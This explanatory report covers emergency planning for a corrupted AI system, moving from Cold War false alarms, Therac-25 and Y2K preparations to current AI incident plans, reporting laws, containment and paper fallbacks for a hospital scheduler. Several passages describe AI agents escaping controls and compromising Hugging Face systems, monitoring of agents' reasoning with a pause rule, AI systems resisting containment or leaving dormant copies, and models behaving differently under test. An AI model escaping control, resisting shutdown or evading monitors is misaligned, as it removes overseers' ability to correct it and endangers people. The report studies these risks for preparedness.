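On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains that a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape into a computer at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two approaching submarine-launched missiles, and eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews started their engines, although NORAD's staff could see no attack.

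The chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two colleagues to investigate. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, described how a faulty chip had caused the June alarm. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some zeros to twos. The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines a second time.

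The warning system was corrupted, because it kept running but sent out false numbers. Officers recognised the error within minutes, mainly because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The command posts received some of that data directly, so they could check the warnings without relying on the faulty chip. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the country had not been close to nuclear war, but they were less confident that the officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first.

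NORAD had been unable to see what it was sending to the other command posts, so it added a screen that showed this. It also stopped using test messages that looked like attack warnings. The senators had an unclassified version of their findings printed, so anyone could read about these weaknesses and learn that officers had met 147 times between January 1979 and June 1980 to assess a possible threat to North America.

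In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to President Carter, the defence secretary mentioned another six-second false warning from the same component on 28 May. The public did not know about it until the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* described the memo many years later. The secretary also told Carter that engineers had changed the software after 3 June to recognise a repeat of the error, but the change did not immediately work.

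### A resignation over missile defence

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a defence that would make nuclear missiles useless. The programme, which critics called Star Wars, needed software that could detect an attack, tell warheads from decoys and aim weapons at the warheads. David Parnas, a software engineer who had long worked on military projects, joined a Pentagon panel on the programme's computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. He published them for readers who weren't programmers in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985).

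He began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. If an engineer adds a little weight to a bridge, it bends a little more, so the engineer can learn a good deal about the loads in between from a few tests. Software has too many separate states to test them all, and a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different result. Programmers instead make software reliable by using it in realistic conditions and fixing what goes wrong. Programmers traveled to some navy ships by helicopter to do this.

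Missile defence software could not be tested and repaired under real conditions. Nobody could stage a nuclear war as a test, and a real one would be over too quickly for repairs. The enemy could also change its missiles and decoys on the day of an attack, so programmers could not predict the worst case. Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded".

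Some members of the panel thought Parnas had given up too early on a design that hardly existed yet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*. The Eastport Study Group (1986), an official panel, concluded that the software was achievable. The argument took place in public, including in a debate between four computer scientists at MIT in autumn 1985. The national press covered the debate, according to Jacky's *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*. That December, Parnas told a congressional committee that the country could not trust the software, as Gordon (1985) reported in *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. The United States never built the system, so events didn't settle who was right.

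Parnas also listed the conditions under which he had seen software cope with the failure of some of its parts. Engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. The hospital scheduler from the Friday night update can usually miss a deadline safely, since most appointments can move by a few hours. But its failures are unlikely to be independent, because every hospital in the region uses the same model.

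### Collecting reports of failures

In August 1985 Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, started the RISKS Forum, an online digest of computer failures. Readers sent in accounts and argued about the causes, and Neumann chose what to publish. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, supported the forum and reprinted Parnas's essays in its magazine as part of the same effort. The digest let engineers learn from mistakes at other organisations, but it can't be used to measure how often systems fail, because volunteers decided what to report.

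Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and at least three of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the accidents in their 1993 paper, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Earlier models had separate hardware to prevent an overdose, but the manufacturer relied on software for this in the new one. The machine displayed cryptic error messages so often that operators got used to continuing past them. After an overdose in Texas, the manufacturer told the hospital that it knew of no similar accidents, although patients elsewhere had already been hurt. Hospital staff eventually reproduced the fault themselves. Leveson and Turner argued that correcting one programming error after another would not make such a machine safe, because the design had no independent protection against the next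 error.

Thirty years after RISKS began, public warnings about AI often focused on machines that might threaten humanity. In *Rise of Concerns About AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) urged computer scientists to study loss of control even if they thought it unlikely and remote. But they wanted more attention for systems that were beginning to make high-stakes decisions. Such systems could fail because of programming errors, cyberattacks, commands carried out too literally, or confusion when a person took over from the machine. Airline accidents had already happened when pilots took over from an autopilot without fully understanding the situation.

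Dietterich and Horvitz also worried about AI's effects on jobs and wealth and called for an "open, two-way channel" between computer scientists and the public. They did not explain who would run it or who would have to answer the public's questions.

The AI Incident Database, which the non-profit Partnership on AI launched in 2020, is closer to what Neumann did. Anyone can submit a report of harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and editors group the reports by event, with more than a thousand incidents so far. The database depends heavily on news coverage, so it is more likely to include a chatbot's embarrassing answer than a scheduler that quietly delays scans. Newer laws that require companies to report serious incidents to officials may fill part of that gap.

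### The year 2000 problem

All these discussions concerned failures that had already happened or systems that nobody had built, whereas the year 2000 problem was a known fault expected to cause failures in computers that people used every day. Early programmers had stored years as two digits to save expensive memory. In 1999 a program could calculate that someone born in 1940 was 59 by subtracting 40 from 99. A year later, it would subtract 40 from 00 and get minus 40, and a pension system might then stop paying that person.

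President Bill Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion in February 1998 and put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge. The government didn't own most of the computers that mattered, so the council relied largely on persuasion. It recruited more than 20 heads of large companies and public organisations as advisers, met with food and drug suppliers, and published assessments of how ready each industry was.

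In February 1999, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported in *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* that the federal emergency agency's contingency plans were still drafts. It also said that the country had no strategic plan for keeping essential services running, and that many company directors thought the matter was too technical to need their attention.

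Government departments had also been slow to plan for failure. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999) recalls that in March 1998 several of them intended to write contingency plans only if they fell behind with repairs. GAO, the audit agency of Congress, told them to plan anyway, since a system they had repaired could still fail, and so could a supplier's. Its guide, GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Crisis* (1998), set out steps that can be summarised like this:

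1. List the essential services, such as paying veterans' benefits, and make an executive responsible for each one.
2. Write failure scenarios. Assume the loss of every computer system the services depend on, and consider failures of power, telephones and transport.
3. Decide the lowest acceptable level of each service and how soon it must resume.
4. Choose a fallback, such as a simpler program, an outside contractor or additional staff working by hand.
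5. Work out when to start. A fallback that takes eight months to set up and test has to begin by 30 April 1999.
6. Test the fallback, rehearse the people who will run it and correct the plan.
7. Prepare for the weekend itself. A department might shut down its computers on Friday 31 December and restart them in stages the next day.

The second step avoided a lot of argument, because a department that assumed it had lost everything didn't have to guess which program would fail. The nuclear task force had similarly avoided choosing a single accident. GAO's definition of a contingency plan covered the "degradation" of a service as well as its loss, so it comes closer to describing a corrupted system than NIST's wording does. GAO disliked plans that relied on working by hand, because they usually meant hiring and training more people, but accepted them when nothing else would work.

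### The 1998 disclosure law

Each organisation also needed to know whether its suppliers were ready. Suppliers were reluctant to say, because a customer could sue over a reassurance that turned out to be wrong. The Senate committee found the amount of information that public companies disclosed in March 1998 "disappointingly low", and some didn't mention the problem at all.

In October 1998 Congress passed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act. Companies were generally not liable for honest mistakes in statements about their readiness. If a company labelled a statement a readiness disclosure, opponents usually couldn't use it in court as proof of its contents. Competitors could share information about repairs with less fear of competition law, and answers to certain government surveys were exempt from freedom of information requests.

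The act protected companies from lawsuits over what they said, but not from lawsuits over system failures. This was sensible, because a company immune from both would have had less reason to repair anything. Koskinen credited the act with removing "information bottlenecks", according to Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999). But he had supported the law, and nobody can say how much companies would have shared without it. Because of the exemption for surveys, some of the information reached officials and other companies but not the public.

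### What officials told the public

The telephone hotline run by the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion had taken more than 100,000 calls by mid-April 1999, according to the council's list of announcements (1999). In May the council began encouraging towns to hold "community conversations", where residents could question their local power company, bank, hospital and emergency services, which a national assessment could not cover in detail. The meetings were mostly risk communication, since residents had little influence over a bank's repairs. But they also gave hospital managers, for example, a good reason to find out the answers before facing questions in public.

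Officials advised households to prepare as they would for a winter storm, with a few days' food and water, torches and some cash. This was good advice because most people knew how to follow it, and the supplies would be useful even if every computer worked. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, arranged for about $50 billion in extra banknotes in case people withdrew more money than usual. It announced this well in advance, which gave people less reason to rush to the bank.

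International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999) reports that Koskinen told Congress in November that electricity, telephones and banking would keep working, but that "not every system will be fixed". A council centre monitored events around the clock from 30 December to 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000). Nothing serious happened on the night in the countries that had prepared most and, more surprisingly, very little happened in the others.

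### Was the effort worth it?

In *The Y2K scare*, the Australian economist John Quiggin (2005) put the cost of preparing for Y2K at about A$12 billion in Australia and as much as US$500 billion worldwide, and argued that most of the money was wasted. He had been sceptical beforehand and had recommended "fix on failure", or repairing a program when it goes wrong, for most systems. He accepted that a few systems that had to run continuously needed work in advance.

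Quiggin's best evidence comes from places that did much less to prepare for the millennium bug. Italy's official body for the problem first met in February 1999, and its head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. British and American organisations warned travellers about such countries. Yet Italy had no serious breakdowns, and neither did schools and small businesses that had left their computers alone. The President's Council suggested that some countries had fewer problems because they used less advanced technology. Quiggin thought this explanation was absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere, and pointed out that old systems should have been the most vulnerable.

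Quiggin also thought people could have known this by mid-1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, so their accounting programs were using the new dates. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implies a little under twice as many afterwards. Since nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero. But organisations had already repaired many systems by then, so the lack of reported failures is better evidence against further repairs than against those already made.

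Officials drew the opposite conclusion from the same quiet weekend. In USINFO's *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000), Koskinen attributed the lack of trouble to the repairs, and the Senate committee subtitled its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), "Crisis Averted". According to Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, said that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to report their problems. That may be true of small failures, but no government could have hidden a long power cut.

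Engineers have a stronger reply, because they found the faults themselves. Quiggin's *Y2K* returned to the subject 25 years later, and a software engineer wrote in to describe faults in the systems of laboratories that tested samples from millions of patients in Queensland. Some of the tests were urgent, and the samples would spoil if the machines stopped. Quiggin answered that the work had succeeded in large organisations whose systems depended on correct dates, but he objected that everyone else had to copy them. He had sat on the board of a government body that mostly produced reports, and its recommended checks included the microwave ovens.

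Quiggin is persuasive on that narrower question, but the comparison with Italy doesn't show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything. By his own account, Italians did work on their critical systems, so Italy came close to following the policy he recommended. It also used software from international suppliers that had already repaired their products for American customers. Quiggin objected that relying on other people's repairs is inconsistent with the claim that every device needed its own check, which is another good argument against checking minor devices such as microwaves.

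Both sides may also have judged the result too early. In January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women, which it used to estimate the risk of Down's syndrome. Staff wrongly told more than 150 women that their risk was low, and nobody found the fault until May. The computer had not crashed, so fix on failure could not work until somebody noticed the errors.

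Quiggin attributes the overspending to managers' incentives, an explanation that holds however many failures the repairs prevented. A manager who ordered too many checks could always say afterwards that they had worked, while one who ordered too few risked blame and perhaps a lawsuit. Few people inside an organisation therefore had a reason to argue for spending less. Quiggin suggested appointing official sceptics, like the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate", who once argued against candidates for sainthood. He also wanted governments to evaluate such programmes afterwards. Australia's official account of the A$12 billion it spent ran to 17 pages and did not compare the costs with the benefits.

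### A known date, a known fault and no adversary

Planners for the year 2000 had advantages that planners for a corrupted AI system will lack. The Australian Treasury said at the time that "the timing of Y2K is known precisely", according to The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*. GAO could count back from New Year's Eve to tell a department when to start building its fallback, and senior staff could be at their desks at midnight. Planners have no such date for the Friday night update. Governments could also close their year 2000 offices within months, whereas a supplier may update an AI model every few weeks for as long as hospitals use it.

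Engineers also knew what to look for. They could search a program for two-digit years, or set a test computer's clock forward to January 2000 and see what happened. Nobody can search a model's weights for a harmful change in the same way, and standard tests missed the corruption in Alber and colleagues' medical models. GAO's advice to plan for the loss of a service would still help, but planners would also need a way to notice that the service had gone wrong, such as the separate radar data that reassured the officers in 1980.

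Finally, the year 2000 bug had no aims and could not adapt to the repairs. A company could give its customers a list of the systems that still couldn't handle the new dates, and doing so would not make the fault worse. But an attacker who wanted to corrupt the hospital scheduler could use the same kind of list to choose a target. Like the 1998 act, a disclosure law for AI could protect suppliers that honestly report a problem, but Congress would have to decide which details should go only to the hospitals that rely on the model.

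## What plans exist for a corrupted AI system, and who has seen them?

When an AI system is corrupted, someone has to notice the failure, judge how serious it is and call in the right people, contain it, inform the public, and restore the service. By the end of 2026 governments had plans for parts of this work, mostly extensions of their plans for cyberattacks and natural disasters. These plans cover which agencies should coordinate in much more detail than how anyone would notice the failure.

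*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of gaps in the US government's preparation for AI emergencies. It considers three: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign power that steals a powerful model, and users who get a public model to help them make a biological weapon. For each, it examines how officials would find out and what they could then do. In the first scenario, an AI company uses a new model to speed up its own research. Some employees think the model threatens national security, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

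Wasil and colleagues therefore recommended a hotline staffed by people who could understand such a call. They also wanted inspectors inside the companies, written plans with agreed triggers, and regular drills. Their stories are far more dramatic than the hospitals' Friday night update, but the worried employees have the same problem as a nurse who suspects the scheduler.

### Which national plans include AI?

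China has gone furthest in treating AI incidents like other emergencies. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that run generative AI services. The guidelines sort incidents, including tampering with a model, into ten categories and four levels of severity. They follow the four phases of China's emergency law: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

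Zhang and colleagues think China's preparations for an AI catastrophe are still underdeveloped, because its rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. This matters less for the hospitals, whose problem is fairly ordinary. A bigger drawback for them is that the guidelines are written for the company running the model, although the hospitals have to look after the patients.

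The 2025 edition of the United Kingdom's National Risk Register describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each of 89 risks. These risks include a cyberattack on the health and social care system, but not the failure of an AI system as such. The government treats AI as a chronic (long-term) risk and discusses it in a separate analysis that gives no worst case. Hospital planners could use the cyberattack scenario, though it might not help them with a supplier's accidental error.

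The United States is still developing a register of this kind. MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure* reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promised in October 2026 to help the White House with it. The same strategy gives lower priority to "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches", which are plans meant to work whatever the cause. CISA wants to concentrate on the infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm, which is reasonable given its limited resources. But when a system is corrupted, nobody may know the cause for weeks, so hospitals need a plan that doesn't depend on knowing it.

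### Detecting the failure

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, found that detecting these incidents depends mainly on the developers, who test a model before release and monitor it afterwards with few independent checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in use, and people can modify an openly released model without anyone watching. Governments and companies also disagree about what the warning signs are.

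OpenAI has described one of the more concrete plans. In July 2026 some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, escaped their controls and compromised systems at the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI now has another AI system read the agents' written reasoning and alert staff to anything dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

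OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but the company made that estimate after it knew what to look for. The 30-minute rule is the best part of the arrangement because it requires staff who can't decide to stop the agent, which addresses the difficulty of switching off a system that appears to work. The rule is much easier to follow in a laboratory, where a false alarm mostly wastes the company's time, than in a hospital, where it could delay operations.

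China's guidelines similarly recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. This monitoring may catch a forged document or a forbidden request, but it is less likely to catch the corrupted scheduler, because each schedule looks reasonable by itself.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* leaves detection aside and suggests that a response should still work when detection is poor. This is plausible for the catastrophes it considers, some of which would be hard to miss. But the hospitals can't respond to a failure nobody has noticed. National plans could help by making one office responsible for comparing waiting times across hospitals, which requires a clerk with access to the data more than an AI expert.

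### Deciding how serious it is

Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss of control should set off an emergency response, and the companies' safety policies don't agree on one either. The nearest thing the United States has is its scale for cyber incidents. The scale is part of CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan*, which dates from 2016. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) is a draft revision, and it works like this:

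1. Agencies and companies monitor networks and report what they find.
2. A White House group of federal agencies agrees on a severity level from 0 to 5. If the agencies can't agree, the National Security Council decides.
3. At level 2, some of the plan's arrangements for coordination may begin.
4. At level 3 the incident counts as "significant". The government may then form a group to run the response, usually including CISA, the FBI, intelligence officials and the agency responsible for the affected industry.

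The draft defines a cyber incident as an event on a computer network that endangers the integrity, confidentiality or availability of systems or information. This covers a corrupted scheduler, which has lost its integrity even though it is still available. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so it should also cover a supplier's mistake, although much of the plan is about identifying and disrupting attackers.

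In this example, the region with the corrupted scheduler is in the United States. The meanings in this table follow Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, and the events are invented.

| Level | Meaning | What officials know about the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 0, white | Unconfirmed or insignificant | On Monday a nurse reports that an urgent scan has slipped by ten days. |
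| 1, green | Unlikely to have wider consequences | On Tuesday her hospital finds several more delays and suspects a local fault. |
| 2, yellow | Could have wider consequences | On Wednesday a second hospital finds the same pattern. |
| 3, orange | Expected to have a measurable effect on public safety, national security or the economy | On Friday a check of the whole region finds hundreds of delayed urgent patients. |
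| 4, red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | The supplier discovers that it sent the same update to hospitals in 30 states. |
| 5, black | An imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or American lives | Hospitals across the country can't tell which patients are urgent, and ambulance dispatch is failing too. |

In this example the level rises because officials learn more. The patients have been in danger since the first Friday night, but the national plan might not apply until Wednesday, and the full response might not begin until a week after the update. A power cut would move up the scale much faster because everyone can see its effects.

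The wording of the top level is also awkward because, read literally, an imminent threat to American lives could include the first delayed patient. The draft prevents this by having officials consider an incident's scope and scale, but it sets no numbers. The levels are only a rough guide for discussion, which leaves room for both judgement and delay. Officials could reduce the delay by rating a suspected corruption as if it were confirmed, then lowering the level if the evidence turned out to be weak.

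Even at level 3, the plan covers only the computer side of an incident, so other federal procedures would have to deal with the effects on patients. The federal government also typically plays no part in a private organisation's own response, so a private hospital's managers would probably have to decide for themselves whether to keep using the scheduler.

### Containing it

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* proposes two ways to contain a system, depending on why people have lost control. For accidents, such as several AI systems setting off escalating reactions in one another, it recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions set up in advance and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange. For an AI system that deliberately resists, it recommends increasingly drastic steps that officials must authorise, because the system could adapt to each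 one.

The measures in both lists become more drastic as the incident becomes more severe. At the lowest level, class 0, operators might use an automatic off switch, require a person to approve each decision, or isolate part of a network. At class 1, governments might cut off national networks and control access to computing power. At class 2, they might shut down power and factories and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse. All of these measures take away something an AI system needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity.

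Responders must also remove the threat before they relax the measures, because otherwise the problem will return. A hostile system might leave dormant copies of itself on other devices. The hospitals would make this mistake if they cleaned the scheduler and then downloaded the same corrupted update again.

The framework depends on knowing whether an incident is an accident, which nobody at the hospitals knows on Friday night. A circuit breaker is still a good first step because staff can use it before they know the cause and reset it if they were wrong. But it needs a measurable trigger. Stock exchanges can use a fall in prices, while the hospitals would have to choose something like the number of urgent patients who have waited too long. According to the framework, circuit breakers are possible now with relatively little political difficulty, which is believable for a small program in a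 hospital but less so for a law that lets a regulator switch off a company's model throughout a country.

Somani and colleagues warn that ordinary security tools such as firewalls may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. The precedents so far are mild. In February 2024 Google paused Gemini's ability to make pictures of people after a problem with its output. Withdrawing the scheduler would be more serious, because hospitals would need another way to arrange treatment.

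In early 2026, Chinese companies and local governments rapidly adopted OpenClaw, an openly available AI agent. Zhang and colleagues describe how central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. The national cybersecurity response team publicly warned that the agent might misunderstand its instructions and delete emails or important data. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor it and be ready to shut it down. Officials acted on a plausible danger before a disaster happened, but most offices had only just started using the tool. Restricting a system that had replaced the staff who knew the old procedure would be much harder.

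A government may also need help from another country if the model runs there. Wasil and colleagues recommended a way for countries to warn one another quickly about AI emergencies. In September 2026, after a summit between the American and Chinese presidents, the United States announced a channel between the two countries for AI incidents. A warning through such a channel is useful only if the officials who receive it can get a private company to act on it.

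### Reporting to officials

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. The deadlines below come mostly from Zhang and colleagues.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public may see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | An anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027 |
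| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | The office's annual report |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, longer for some other harms | No routine publication of individual reports |

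In California, a developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't use it to obtain them. EU officials must likewise protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The EU code is voluntary, but developers that don't sign it must show in another way that they comply with the underlying law. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

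These rules may not cover the hospital scheduler, because California's law applies to developers of the largest models, and the company that sells the scheduler is unlikely to be one of them. But suppose the scheduler runs on one of those models. If an attacker altered the model's weights and a patient died as a result, the model's developer would have to report it. If the cause was an honest mistake by the developer, it might not have to report the death unless the total harm reached more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The duty to report may therefore depend on a cause that takes weeks to establish.

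A 2022 US federal law would require organisations that run critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24. It has no practical force until CISA issues the detailed rule, which the White House was still reviewing on 11 November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The 72 hours start when an organisation reasonably believes an incident has happened. An organisation usually reaches that belief soon after a system breaks, but a hospital that still trusts its corrupted scheduler could go months without reporting the incident and still not miss the deadline.

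Zhang and colleagues argue that quick reports let governments respond quickly. This works only if the office receiving a report has staff who understand it and a plan to carry out. California sensibly gave the job of receiving reports to its emergency managers, who already run responses to fires and earthquakes. But the law mainly specifies what developers must report, and the office still needs instructions for what to do if it learns overnight that a model used by 40 hospitals can no longer be trusted.

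### Informing the public

None of these reports has to go to the patients. In California, the nurse can at least report to the emergency office, which must also accept reports from the public. This is close to the hotline that Wasil and colleagues wanted, but it will help catch a corrupted scheduler only if hospital staff know it exists.

Under the draft American plan, agencies and affected companies should try to make their public messages consistent, and agencies should publish, as widely and quickly as possible, guidance on limiting the damage. Such guidance is mostly for the people who look after computer systems. Patients need their hospital to tell them whether their appointments are still right and whom to call if they aren't. People who live near an American nuclear plant receive instructions every year and can expect a siren, but the hospitals' patients have received nothing similar.

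Companies have few settled rules for telling the public about serious incidents either. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI was still working on a formal policy for this. Without such a policy, a company has to decide what to disclose when disclosure would hurt it most. Agreeing beforehand on a template for a brief notice would take an afternoon, and the supplier could then fill in the name of the service, the date of the update and the advice to users.

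### Recovering

Recovery gets the least practical detail. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* points out that a society would have to recover from the containment as well as the incident, since shutting down power or networks does enormous harm. It suggests judging a recovery by whether government still functions and people can still choose their future, as well as by how fast services return. Those are good tests after a catastrophe, but they give a hospital manager little practical guidance.

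Under the draft American plan, the secretary of homeland security can declare a significant incident, which opens a special fund when other resources are likely to be insufficient. The declaration lasts 120 days unless the secretary renews it or ends it early. If the government formed a group to run the response, the plan requires an official to review the group's work and report within 30 days. China's guidelines also call for companies to assess their own response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues recommend reviews that don't blame individuals, since people are more honest when they aren't afraid of punishment.

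For the hospitals, the hardest part of recovery would come after the software was working again. Restoring an earlier version corrects future schedules, but it doesn't identify the patients the corrupted version had already moved down the list. Staff would have to check every decision made since the update, urgent cases first, against records the model could not have altered. A hospital that keeps only the latest schedule would have nothing to compare it with. Planners should therefore require a separate daily copy of the waiting list, which costs very little and would also help staff notice the failure.

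### Who has taken part in the exercises?

CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security with private companies in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia talking through an incident that involved an AI system. CISA used this exercise and a second one to write a guide to sharing information about AI incidents, which it published in January 2025. The guide is public, but the people who depend on the systems did not take part in the exercises.

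RAND ran seven two-hour games between June 2025 and April 2026. RAND's *Infinite Potential* says the players included former federal officials, academics and law students, and they played the president's most senior security advisers. In the scenario, China uses an influence campaign to exploit Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, and physical attacks on AI infrastructure follow. Players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond. They also thought state and local officials might face the attacks first, without clear communication from Washington.

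Both findings are relevant to the hospitals, where people would also be arguing about the cause while local staff dealt with the effects. But RAND did not test what happens when an AI system itself becomes corrupted, and a two-hour role-play shows what the participants found difficult, not how a real government would behave. An exercise for the scheduler would need a ward nurse, a night manager and somebody from the supplier, and it should start before they know that anything is wrong.

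AI companies also prepare for a catastrophe, mostly in private. On 9 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were discussing what would happen after one. According to NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident*, they had in mind a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, electricity or water, and they were preparing for the public and political reaction. The story's text in Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026) says that the companies are focusing on educating members of Congress, partly because they want to influence the laws that would follow.

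A water company can't use a plan for briefing Congress, but OpenAI may well have more practical plans that outsiders haven't seen. It told Axios that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't regard them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Many people in the industry reportedly expect a major event within six to twelve months, but others are sceptical. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quotes Greg Notch, technology chief of the security company Expel, who called one warning about a swarm of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched". Outsiders can't tell who is right from the news reports, which describe the feared outcome but not the steps that lead to it.

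Governments have been more open about the outline of their plans than about the details. CISA took public comments on its draft until February 2025 and held three listening sessions, each with more than 100 people. Matthews still described the update as a draft in an article from late 2026. CISA says the draft does not give step-by-step instructions, because every incident is different. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* that the agency has also given its staff internal guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's ability to respond.

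Some details should stay confidential, such as the private phone numbers of the people on call. But a hospital can't prepare properly unless it knows who will call it, what that person can order it to do and how long help will take to arrive. CISA could tell every hospital this without telling an attacker how to corrupt a model.

### Should governments limit their emergency powers beforehand?

A governor who learned about the scheduler might want to order every hospital to stop using it. Many American states have emergency laws that could allow this, although legislators wrote them for floods, fires and enemy attacks. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* points out that these laws often define a disaster as almost any event that threatens life or property. Many of the laws let a governor who has declared an emergency suspend regulations, restrict people's movements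 and take over private property.

The institute, a libertarian think tank, wants legislators to limit these powers before an AI emergency. Its best evidence comes from the Covid-19 pandemic. Michigan's governor relied on a 1945 law that let her extend an emergency indefinitely, until the state's highest court struck the law down. Pennsylvania's voters changed their constitution in 2021 so that an emergency declaration lasts only 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Both states settled the limits after governors had used the powers, when people already had strong feelings about particular decisions.

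The Cato Institute is right about the timing, but its first proposed limit would be hard to apply to a corrupted system. It wants governors to act only on objective, verifiable findings, and doesn't think an AI company's internal warning should be enough until someone independent has examined it. On the Friday night of the update, a warning from the supplier might be the only evidence anyone has. Checking it could take days, during which the scheduler would keep delaying patients.

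A strict time limit would suit this kind of emergency better than a strict trigger. The law could let a governor suspend a particular AI system for three days after a credible warning, and require independent confirmation for anything longer. If the warning was wrong, the hospitals would have lost three days of normal scheduling. The law could also limit the order to the system named in it, since a governor can put a few hospitals back on paper lists without the power to seize a data centre.

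## What can a society fall back on when an AI system is switched off?

A governor's order could shut down a hospital's AI scheduler within minutes, but patients would still need their scans and operations. Switching off a corrupted system ends the harm it was causing but may cause new harm, and how much depends on the fallback. A fallback needs a working alternative, people who still know how to use it, and a rule for when to change over.

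### Working on paper

Hospitals already have downtime procedures, which tell staff how to work when the computers stop. The details differ, but they usually go like this:

1. While everything is working, a few computers on the wards regularly save a read-only copy of the essential records, such as patients' medicines and allergies.
2. When the main system stops, a manager declares downtime. Staff print the saved records and take out a supply of blank forms.
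3. Doctors write their orders by hand, and somebody carries them or phones them through to the laboratory and the pharmacy.
4. Once the system returns, staff type the paper records into it.

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 was the kind of failure these procedures are for. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that the update had already affected 8.5 million computers. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet installed it but didn't repair the ones that had crashed. A fallback therefore has to last until repairs are finished, which can be long after the original fault is fixed.

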